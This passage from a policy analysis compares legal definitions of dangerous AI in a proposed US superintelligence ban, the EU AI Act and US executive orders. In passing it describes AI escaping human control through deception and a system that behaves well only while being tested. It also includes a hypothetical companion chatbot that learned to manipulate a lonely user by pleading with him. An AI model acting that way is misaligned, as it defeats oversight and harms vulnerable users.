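None of these clauses requires that anyone was harmed or that the developer intended harm. The second is the closest to an effect-based definition, but it applies even to a system that never uses the power it has.

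The comparison with humans is hard to apply without further rules. On a list of 100 office tasks, a model might beat a typical adult on 60 and a specialist on 10. It would be illegal if compared with the typical adult but legal if compared with the specialist. The result also depends on which tasks are listed, since a list with 40 kinds of programming would give a different answer from one with 40 kinds of nursing.

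The sponsors seem to have narrowed this clause before they introduced the bill. On 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced a ban on machines that humans cannot control. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, so a model that only equalled people in a few dozen fields might have qualified. It also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level, which would have dealt with abilities that testers miss.

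The precursor list serves some of the same purposes as the treaty's compute limits. A laboratory can test whether a system hacks or helps with weapons, though not whether it could destroy humanity. The list therefore replaces a forecast with measurable tasks, and it applies long before a system is superintelligent. But the reported clauses contain no scores. "Deceive humans" could describe any chatbot that can write a convincing lie on request, and a program that edits its own instructions arguably modifies its own functions.

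Reason argues that the bill would therefore outlaw leading models already in use. It cites the sponsors' statement in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack. It also cites a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

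The article is an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, but its reading of the clause is hard to dispute. A press release doesn't establish that a particular model has the trait, and a court might read "automate" to mean doing the whole job without people. Still, a prosecutor could bring a case over a model released in 2026 without stretching the clause's meaning. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. That fits the compute clause, which doesn't cover smaller models, but it is harder to reconcile with a ban on possessing any system, whatever its size, that can deceive people.

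Criminal liability makes the vague wording a more serious problem. Reason points out that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, so a court would ask what a developer knew when it started a training run whose result nobody could yet test. The size of the run would be obvious evidence. The institute's article on compute thresholds similarly suggests that courts in civil cases could treat training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable.

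The treaty and the bill would treat some models very differently. Training the 200-billion-parameter model on eight trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations. The treaty forbids that run, but the bill's pause doesn't cover it. Whether the model is legal under the bill depends on what it can do once trained. A small model trained with 10^21 operations would fall below even the treaty's reporting threshold, but if it were very good at breaking into computers, the bill would make possessing it a crime.

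Casar has since suggested a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The existing bill uses that term once without defining it, so the shorter one would need a definition. A ban on any AI that helps with AI research would cover the programming assistants that engineers use every day, but if the ban covered only research with no human involvement, developers could easily comply by keeping one person in the process to approve the results. A workable definition would have to fall between the two, probably by setting a legal threshold for the measured speed-up or the share of the work done by AI.

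## How both kinds of definition have worked in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, uses both kinds of definition but attaches different consequences to them. Article 5 bans practices defined by their harm, their purpose or the setting where AI is used. Article 51 sets a threshold of 10^25 training operations, and developers whose models exceed it only take on extra duties. A company can therefore break the Act by selling a small program that reads employees' moods at work, but not simply by training a very large model.

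### What the eight original bans depend on

Article 5 started with eight bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its interpretation of them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

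| Banned practice | What the ban depends on | Does someone have to show harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Technique and effect | Yes, significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation | The victim's situation and the effect | Yes, as for manipulation |
| Social scoring | How someone treats people because of the score | Partly: the treatment must be disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated context |
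| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Purpose, and reliance on profiling or personality traits alone | No |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of images | Method of collecting data | No |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Function and place, except for medical or safety reasons | No |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Function | No |
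| Identifying people in public in real time for the police | Use, with exceptions such as searches for certain victims and suspects | No |

Only two of the bans require significant harm. In most of the others, lawmakers decided in advance that the practice was too dangerous to allow, so an employer who uses a webcam program to infer staff moods breaks the Act even if nobody is harmed.

The ban on face scraping comes closest to a technical definition, because it describes how a program gathers its pictures. But none of the bans sets a threshold for computing operations or test scores, and none prohibits a system just for having a certain ability. The European Commission discusses the example of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) may sell it, but should forbid the banned uses in its terms and act on reports of misuse. An employer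 who uses it to infer the emotions of staff breaks the ban, whatever the contract says.

The bans also apply later in a system's life than the compute ceilings in the previous section. They cover selling, supplying and using AI, but not earlier research and testing. The European Commission accepts that a developer may experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, possessing a system that can deceive people could be a crime.

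The Act does not cover weapons, including the autonomous weapons that states have discussed in Geneva, because it excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than on who runs the system, so it covers a private contractor that identifies faces for an intelligence agency. If the army lends its system to the police, the Act applies to the police use. A company that offers one face-recognition system to both police and intelligence agencies must comply with the Act as its provider, although the agencies may still use it for national security.

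### The elements of the manipulation ban

Article 5(1)(a) is the Act's nearest equivalent to the rule against superfluous injury, since it forbids a broad kind of harm without naming a device. It covers AI that uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority has to establish every element and a plausible causal link between them.

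The European Commission gives examples of each technique. A subliminal technique might flash an image too quickly for a viewer to notice. A manipulative technique exploits biases or weaknesses to undermine free choice. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to steal money.

A technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation. A system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because people gave high ratings to manipulative answers. The guidelines also mention a system that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only during the test. They are more lenient about a chatbot that invents facts by mistake, if its developer has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive settings such as health care.

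The distortion of behaviour can be the system's objective or merely its effect. Either way, the technique must "appreciably" impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission's benchmark, borrowed from consumer law, is the average person in the group concerned. An authority can also consider the effect on one individual if the system tailors its manipulation to each user. It can act before behaviour changes if there is enough evidence that the technique is likely to change it.

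Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these. The European Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It also says the effect on each individual must be significant. The ban might therefore not apply to a fraudulent chatbot that takes €40 from each of 100,000 people, a total of €4 million, because few of the victims would suffer much.

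The harm requirement also allows useful deception. A company may send its staff fake phishing messages written by AI to teach them about fraud, because the messages do no significant harm. A ban on the capability to deceive would need a separate exception for such training.

Causation depends largely on what harm the developer could have foreseen and what it did to prevent it. In its guidelines, the European Commission recommends clear information, user controls and safeguards that follow industry standards. Harm from outside causes that the developer could not foresee or control doesn't count. The Commission also gives authorities two instructions that could easily conflict. They should read the bans narrowly, because the bans carry the Act's highest fines, but take a precautionary approach to children and other vulnerable groups.

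### A companion chatbot under the ban

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot to adults in the EU. The chatbot remembers what users tell it and says that it loves them. When they try to log off, it begs them to stay and says it is afraid of being alone. Engineers trained the chatbot to keep conversations going, and it learned to plead during that training, without anyone at the company writing the pleas. A lonely man of forty talks to it through most nights for several months, loses his job and becomes severely depressed.

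The company has clearly put the system on the market, which would be true even if the app were free. The pleas probably count as a manipulative technique, since they play on guilt and the guidelines include techniques that a system learns by itself. The company could reply that the behaviour was incidental, but the European Commission accepts this only if the provider took appropriate preventive measures. A notice saying that the companion is an AI would reduce the deception, but the pleas could still be manipulative because people may be unable to resist an influence they know about.

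To show distortion, an authority could ask for the results of the company's experiments. If users stay for three hours a day when the chatbot pleads and two hours when it doesn't, the pleas affect behaviour. But a good television series also keeps people up at night, so the authority would also have to show that the pleas impaired users' ability to decide, perhaps from messages in which users said they wanted to stop and felt they couldn't.

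Severe depression and the loss of a job probably count as significant harm. Causation is harder to prove, because the man was already lonely and the company could say he would have become depressed anyway. But the authority can avoid that argument by showing that the app is reasonably likely to cause such harm among its users. A pattern across many cases would be better evidence of that than one man's medical history.

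On these facts the app is probably illegal. The European Commission gives a similar example of a companion that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour. It says the ban does not cover a companion that is just as humanlike and engaging but unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Both could run on the same model, with identical training compute and test scores, so a technical threshold could not separate them. Telling them apart by effect requires a lot of evidence about users.

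The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would not apply to the man's loneliness. That ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation such as extreme poverty, and the guidelines treat loneliness as something anyone may experience. If he were fourteen, the ban would apply, and the authority would not need to prove that the pleas impaired his ability to make an informed decision.

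Consumer groups doubt that this is enough. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the harms of companion apps are hard to address through enforcement, especially when they are psychological. BEUC wants the Act to recognise damage from dependency without requiring physical harm. The Commission's guidelines already treat psychological harm as sufficient on its own, so an amendment would mainly turn non-binding advice into law and would not make the damage much easier to prove.

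The European Commission has so far chosen to wait. In its first review of the bans, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it says that the most harmful AI companions may already fall under Article 5 and that it will monitor the rest. It also plans to watch how national authorities interpret significant financial harm in cases of AI-assisted fraud.

### Why the original bans missed sexual deepfakes

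In early January 2026, people began using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real women and girls. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) cites an estimate by AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, of at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January. Regulators said some of the material amounted to child sexual abuse.

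The European Commission concluded in its review that neither the ban on manipulation nor the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers AI systems that make fake nude pictures, because these systems don't manipulate victims into harmful behaviour. The manipulation ban applies only when a technique changes what somebody does and that change leads to harm. The victim of a fake nude picture is obviously harmed, but may never have used the system or made any decision.

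This was at least a change of emphasis. In guidelines issued fifteen months earlier, the European Commission had listed AI that generates child abuse material among its examples of harm under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. A company that read the guidelines could reasonably have thought such systems were already illegal under Article 5.

The problem was visible before Grok. For its review, the European Commission examined 3,791 incidents that a public database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. It selected about 30 percent for closer study, and about two-thirds of those (roughly 750) raised questions under Article 5. Sexual deepfakes were one of the groups it flagged. These proportions are rough because the database relies mostly on short summaries of news reports from around the world.

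There was little official pressure for a new ban at first. When the European Commission consulted national governments in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, largely because they had no experience of enforcing it. One government suggested banning AI intended to develop or spread harmful software. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover this, but that it would keep the question under review.

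The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include a ban on intimate images either. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council (which represents national governments) and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026. The Next Web calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" and reports that 57 members of the Parliament had pushed for it.

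As with blinding lasers, lawmakers dealt with a case that the general rules had left open by naming it.

### The ban on intimate images and child abuse material

The new bans were part of a larger package that also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). Because members voted on the whole package, the result is a poor measure of support for the bans themselves. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The bans began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

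The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

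Neither point requires proof that the victim suffered or behaved differently. An investigator has to examine what the system produced, which is much easier than showing that a chatbot caused a user's depression.

On its own, this wording could ban most capable image generators, since many could produce such pictures if nothing stopped them. Article 5(1a) therefore limits the ban on selling or supplying a system to two situations:

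- The provider intends the system to generate or manipulate the forbidden material.
- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

A deployer (a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority) breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Article 5(1b) also exempts some edits to existing intimate images, such as brightening a picture or changing its background, provided the edit doesn't expose more of the body or alter the nature of a sexual act.

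The law does not ban the underlying capability. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain its articles, state that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the ability to generate images. Capability still matters as evidence of what outcome a developer should have foreseen. Providers may offer the capability with good safeguards, but offering it without them can be unlawful.

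This rule goes further than the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans only weapons designed to blind. A similar rule for lasers would have made the manufacturer of a rangefinder responsible for preventing people from shining it into someone's eyes. The manufacturer would find that difficult once a soldier has the rangefinder, but a company that runs an image generator on its own servers can inspect requests and block them.

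### Two image systems under the new rule

An app advertised as a way to undress anyone in a photograph has a clear intended purpose, and its provider breaks the ban by offering it in the EU. Nobody has to test how often the app works or look for safeguards.

The provider might try to avoid the ban by calling the app a photo editor. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a false description could weaken a case based on intended purpose. It would not help with the second situation in Article 5(1a). If ordinary users can upload a picture and repeatedly get a nude image back, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and without safeguards the app is still illegal.

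An app that lets adult performers generate images of themselves could be lawful. The European Union expects the app's provider to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A tick-box saying "I have permission" would probably not be enough, because someone with a stolen photograph could tick it too.

The second system is a general image model that people use for advertisements, illustrations and holiday cards. Its developer doesn't intend it to undress anyone. Suppose that users try to make it do so 200,000 times in one month, and that 60 percent of the attempts succeed because the developer has added no filters. The system has then produced 120,000 forbidden images, so the developer can hardly say the outcome was unforeseeable or hard to reproduce.

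Now suppose the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that checks finished pictures and suspends users who keep trying, all of which are measures listed in the EU's recitals. The success rate falls to 0.5 percent, which still means 1,000 images a month. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Under the more lenient recitals, it is enough for the measures to match the state of the art and either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The developer has a good defence under the recitals, provided it also corrects the failures that people report, but on a strict reading of the article, 1,000 images a month look like a failure to prevent the material.

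A developer could therefore complain that the law never defines "reasonable and adequate". The recitals list possible measures but give no acceptable failure rate. Because the requirement refers to the state of the art, it can also become stricter while a system stays the same. If competitors develop much better filters, safeguards that were adequate in December 2026 may not be adequate two years later.

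The complaint is partly justified, given the size of the fines. But a fixed limit on the failure rate would treat very different amounts of harm alike. At 0.5 percent, a service with 200 attempts a month produces one image, while a service with 20 million produces 100,000. The open wording lets an authority consider that difference. The uncertainty it creates also mostly affects general systems, since a provider that intends to make forbidden material can have little doubt that the ban applies.

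Models that anyone can download are harder to classify. The developer can't monitor requests once people have their own copy, and the law doesn't specify whether fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals is a "significant technical modification". The European Union says only that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and mentions open-source releases. A free licence gives no exemption from Article 5, so developers of open models have to decide, with little guidance, how much protection is enough.

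The rule is clearer for users. A designer who makes furniture advertisements with an unfiltered model does not break this ban, even if the model accidentally produces a nude image. Someone who gets around good filters to make a fake nude of a colleague breaks it if they count as a deployer. The Act generally exempts private individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal reasons. But the European Commission considers that criminal activity is never purely personal, so the exemption may depend on whether the picture is a crime under national law.

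Testers also needed an exception, because they may have to get a model to produce child abuse material to find out whether it can. The European Union allows this where national law provides a defence, and gives red-teaming and police investigations as examples.

### The 10^25 threshold as a presumption

The Act's rules on general-purpose models cover the model itself, while the bans in Article 5 cover the systems that companies build with it. A chatbot can come under both. The model's developer may have to assess the model's risks because of its size, and a company that offers the chatbot must avoid harmful manipulation.

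Article 51 places extra duties on a model that has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is based on capability, and its standard rises as the most advanced models improve. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations meets the standard, which makes the definition easier to apply because the Commission doesn't have to test the model first.

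A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The nine-trillion-token training run in the previous section crosses the threshold and takes about 100 days on 10,000 chips. If the developer decides on that run the day training begins, the Commission should receive notice about 86 days before the run ends.

The developer can then contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that used a wasteful training method on poor data might cross the threshold with a model that performs far worse than the leading ones. The company must persuade the Commission, and the extra duties remain if the Commission rejects its arguments. As the leading models improve, a developer just above the threshold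 will find it easier to argue that its model no longer matches them.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts. The trillion-parameter model from the previous section falls outside the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it if its capabilities or impact were equivalent.

Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model. Some criteria describe how the developer built the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences. The Commission also considers benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and access to tools, and how many people use the model. A model is presumed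 to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Designation combines compute, capability and reach, which partly addresses the complaint that relying on a single number misses dangerous models. Six months after designation, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider.

None of these steps bans the model, and a developer that carries out the extra duties may keep training and selling it. The Commission can tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a model if necessary, but not on the basis of a count of operations alone. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would use the same figure to pause development.

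The Act also makes the threshold easier to change than the bans. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. It can update the criteria in Annex XIII in the same way. The Commission notes, however, that only new legislation can change the bans listed in Article 5.

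This division makes sense because a number based on current technology needs more frequent revision than a ban on manipulation. Yet lawmakers had to amend the harm-based list within two years of the Act's entry into force. Despite strong political pressure after the Grok affair, the new bans took eleven months to apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

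### Enforcement up to December 2026

According to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), national authorities supervise most AI systems, including most banned ones, while the European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Member states had to choose their authorities and national contact points by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries.

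Sources differ on when authorities could first enforce Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, but the European Commission says the enforcement rules apply from 2 August 2026. Both dates have some basis in the Act, because its chapter on penalties began to apply a year before its chapter on market surveillance. The later date seems more important in practice, because an authority needs powers to investigate before it can fine anyone.

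The Commission's powers over model developers also took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the main ones as demanding documents, obtaining access to a model for evaluation, requiring a developer to reduce risks and imposing fines.

| Company's worldwide annual turnover | Maximum fine for a banned practice | Maximum fine for breaching the duties on models |
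|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €700 million (7 percent) | €300 million (3 percent) |
| €300 million | €35 million (fixed amount) | €15 million (fixed amount) |

The maximum fine for a large company is the percentage of turnover or the fixed amount, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that for small firms, the maximum for a banned practice is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000 for selling a nudification app. That may be a weak deterrent if the app is very profitable and its owners can start another company.

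There was little enforcement to assess before the summer of 2026. In its May review, the European Commission reported a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions and said it could not evaluate them more fully until they had applied for longer. The Commission could not fine model developers until August. A completed case by early December would be surprising, because four months is a short time to examine a model, hear the company and reach a decision. By then, the image bans had applied for only a few days.

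The Commission has also used older laws against some of the same risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026 under other EU digital legislation. In future cases, it may be difficult to tell which law led a company to change its chatbot, since the reason could be rules on online platforms, data protection or consumer rights.

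The 2026 amendments made the AI Office responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those embedded in very large online platforms. It would therefore normally handle a case like Grok's. If a national authority asks it to act on one of these systems, the AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. A small firm that builds a nudification app on someone else's model would usually remain the responsibility of a national authority. The simplest cases under the new ban therefore depend on the national authorities, which were the slowest part of the enforcement system to start.

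## How both kinds of definition have worked in US executive orders

The main US executive orders on AI since 2023 have not banned any class of AI model. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on very large models and computing clusters. President Trump's order of June 2026 invites companies to let the government examine models that are unusually good at hacking. In September 2026, Trump gave AI a new official name but kept its legal definition.

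An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can revoke it just as fast.

### Dual-use foundation models

Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) created a category called the "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" normally describes technology with both civilian and military applications. To fall into the category, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be useful in a wide range of contexts, and be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of the data, so nobody has to label each example.

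The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target; and using deception to escape human control.

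This definition was based on capabilities, but its drafters chose those capabilities based on the harms they could cause. It did not depend on anyone's intentions or on a company's safeguards. A model that refused to discuss nerve agents still met the definition if it had the underlying ability.

The definition set no threshold scores. In the earlier example of a trial with 100 beginners, a model seemed to add 20 percentage points to their success rate. A developer with that result couldn't have told from the order whether 20 points amounted to "substantially lowering the barrier of entry". The list of dangerous tasks was also open-ended, so a developer who had checked all three examples still couldn't be sure that a model fell outside the category.

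### The interim thresholds

The order therefore used numbers to determine who had to report. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update technical conditions for models and clusters. Three thresholds applied until the Secretary defined those conditions.

| What the company trained or owned | Interim threshold | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Ten times the European threshold |
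| A model trained primarily on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | A thousandth of the general threshold |
| A computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second at full speed, in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second | About 100,000 H100 chips |

The order counted operations on whole numbers as well as floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid it by switching number formats.

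The biological threshold didn't fit the definition very well. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with seven billion parameters crosses it after about 2.4 trillion tokens, which might be letters of genetic code. Seven billion is well short of the definition's "tens of billions", and a model that only predicts gene sequences is hardly useful in a wide range of contexts. Its developer apparently had to report it anyway. This inconsistency was probably sensible, because a lower threshold for one dangerous field partly addresses Gupta and Reddie's later complaint that compute limits miss small specialised models.

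The word "primarily" left a gap, though. If it meant more than half, a developer could have trained a model with 10^25 operations and used 45 percent of them on biological sequences. That would have been 45 times the biological threshold, but the model would have been subject only to the general threshold of 10^26 and fallen well below it.

The cluster threshold also had gaps. A cluster at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in a month at 40 percent of full speed. With half as many chips, a company could do the same in two months at 40 percent without having to report the cluster, but this mattered little because it would still have had to report the model. In biology the cluster threshold was almost no help, because 1,000 H100s, which fall far below it, could complete a run of 10^23 operations in about three days at 40 percent of full speed. The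 government would have learned of such a run only if the developer reported it.

### What companies had to report

The order made the reports compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence. Companies had to tell the government about training they were doing or planning, who held the model's parameters, and how they protected the training and the parameters from theft. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

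Companies also had to hand over the results of red-teaming tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to supply the results of any tests it had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software flaws and the model's ability to copy itself, so a company that had run none would have had little to send.

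The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their computing power to train a large model that could be useful for malicious hacking.

Companies reported to the government privately, so there is little public evidence of how many models or clusters the thresholds covered or what officials learned. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the reporting duty. If it took all 90, the duty applied for just under a year before Trump revoked the order.

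### Whether the definition failed

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148.

Trump's stated reasons for the revocation were political and economic. In the December order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". In his June 2026 order, he likewise complained of the previous administration's "bureaucratic constraints" on developers. Neither passage mentions the thresholds covering a harmless model or missing a dangerous one.

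Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was high when he set it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released the following year, took a little over a third as much computation. This weakens a critic's possible objection that the burden depends partly on the definition, since a low threshold makes more companies report. California's SB 53 later adopted the same threshold, so at least one legislature still found it usable after the revocation.

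The episode also weakens Gupta and Reddie's argument that officials find it easy to drop a rule that names no harm. Biden's order named weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Trump still dropped it at once. Gupta and Reddie could answer that the named harms mattered little because a count of operations decided who had to report. That is fair, but a different definition probably would not have saved an order that the new president had decided to remove.

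The revocation is therefore evidence about the order's political support, but it is very little evidence about whether the order's definition worked. The vague part was never applied in a public case, and the numerical part was in force only briefly.

### A secret test of hacking ability

By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration wanted its own early access to powerful models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes growing fears of catastrophic cyberattacks that use AI. Trump postponed signing an order in May and two weeks later signed a version with less federal oversight. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days of access to new models, but the final order gives it up to 30.

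Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains no compute threshold. It directs several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't describe the tests or the score. TechTarget expected the process to focus on models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own. That ability was one of the three dangerous abilities in Biden's definition.

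The decision belongs to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's secret networks. The Director must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The scope of the decision is not entirely clear. The phrase "such a determination" comes straight after the instruction to the agencies to set the threshold, so it may refer to the threshold alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as also giving the Director the final decision on individual models. Either way, the order provides for no outside check on the result.

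The 2023 and 2026 orders would pick out quite different things.

| Model or cluster | Biden's interim thresholds | Trump's June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 2 × 10^26 operations, poor at hacking | Developer had to report it | Apparently not covered |
| Specialised model, 10^24 operations, excellent at hacking | Below the threshold | Covered if it passes the classified threshold |
| Gene-sequence model, 3 × 10^23 operations | Developer had to report it | Apparently not covered |
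| Cluster of 120,000 H100 chips | Owner had to report it | Not covered |

The specialised hacking model is the best case for the new approach, because a direct test can find it when a count of operations would miss it. But the new order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model like the gene-sequence one could be very good at helping people make biological weapons and still not be a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from AI safety, such as keeping models in line with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

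Biden's trigger could also apply before training began. Under Trump's order, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, but only once there is something to test. The law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, warns that developers may not know exactly where the threshold is, because the benchmark is classified. A company therefore can't easily determine on its own whether its model is covered.

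### Access for up to 30 days

A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which could be companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The order sets no minimum period for the government's access. Partners may get the model well before the public does, but the order doesn't specify how long before.

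Early access lets defenders use the model to find and repair flaws in their own networks before criminals have the same tool. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. So the government uses the same category to decide which models to examine for danger and which to share with defenders, and a ban on covered models would prevent that sharing.

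Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, both the May draft and the final text ruled out such a system. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

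That clause prevents agencies from reading a licensing power into this section of the order, but it doesn't cancel powers they hold under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the restriction in effect shut the models down worldwide. The piece summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who objected that the government had no coherent legal standard for when to use this power.

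This was closer to a ban than anything in the executive orders, and the government imposed it without first defining a class of dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service describes the model involved as "showing advanced cyber capabilities", so the government was evidently worried about capability. But Anthropic had no published threshold to measure its models against beforehand.

### Crimes that don't depend on the model

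The June order also uses a definition based on use and harm. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit further crimes once inside. Linklaters notes that this creates no new offences. Prosecutors would rely on existing laws against computer crime, wire fraud and identity fraud.

The model's score on the classified benchmark makes no difference here. Someone who breaks into a bank's network with a small free model can be guilty of the same crime as someone who uses a covered frontier model, and a company that tests its own network with either commits no crime. This avoids having to classify models, but prosecutors can act only after a break-in or an attempt. The voluntary review is meant to cover the period before that.

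### The framework that nobody published

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish the benchmark and the rules for voluntary review. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to make it public. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it.

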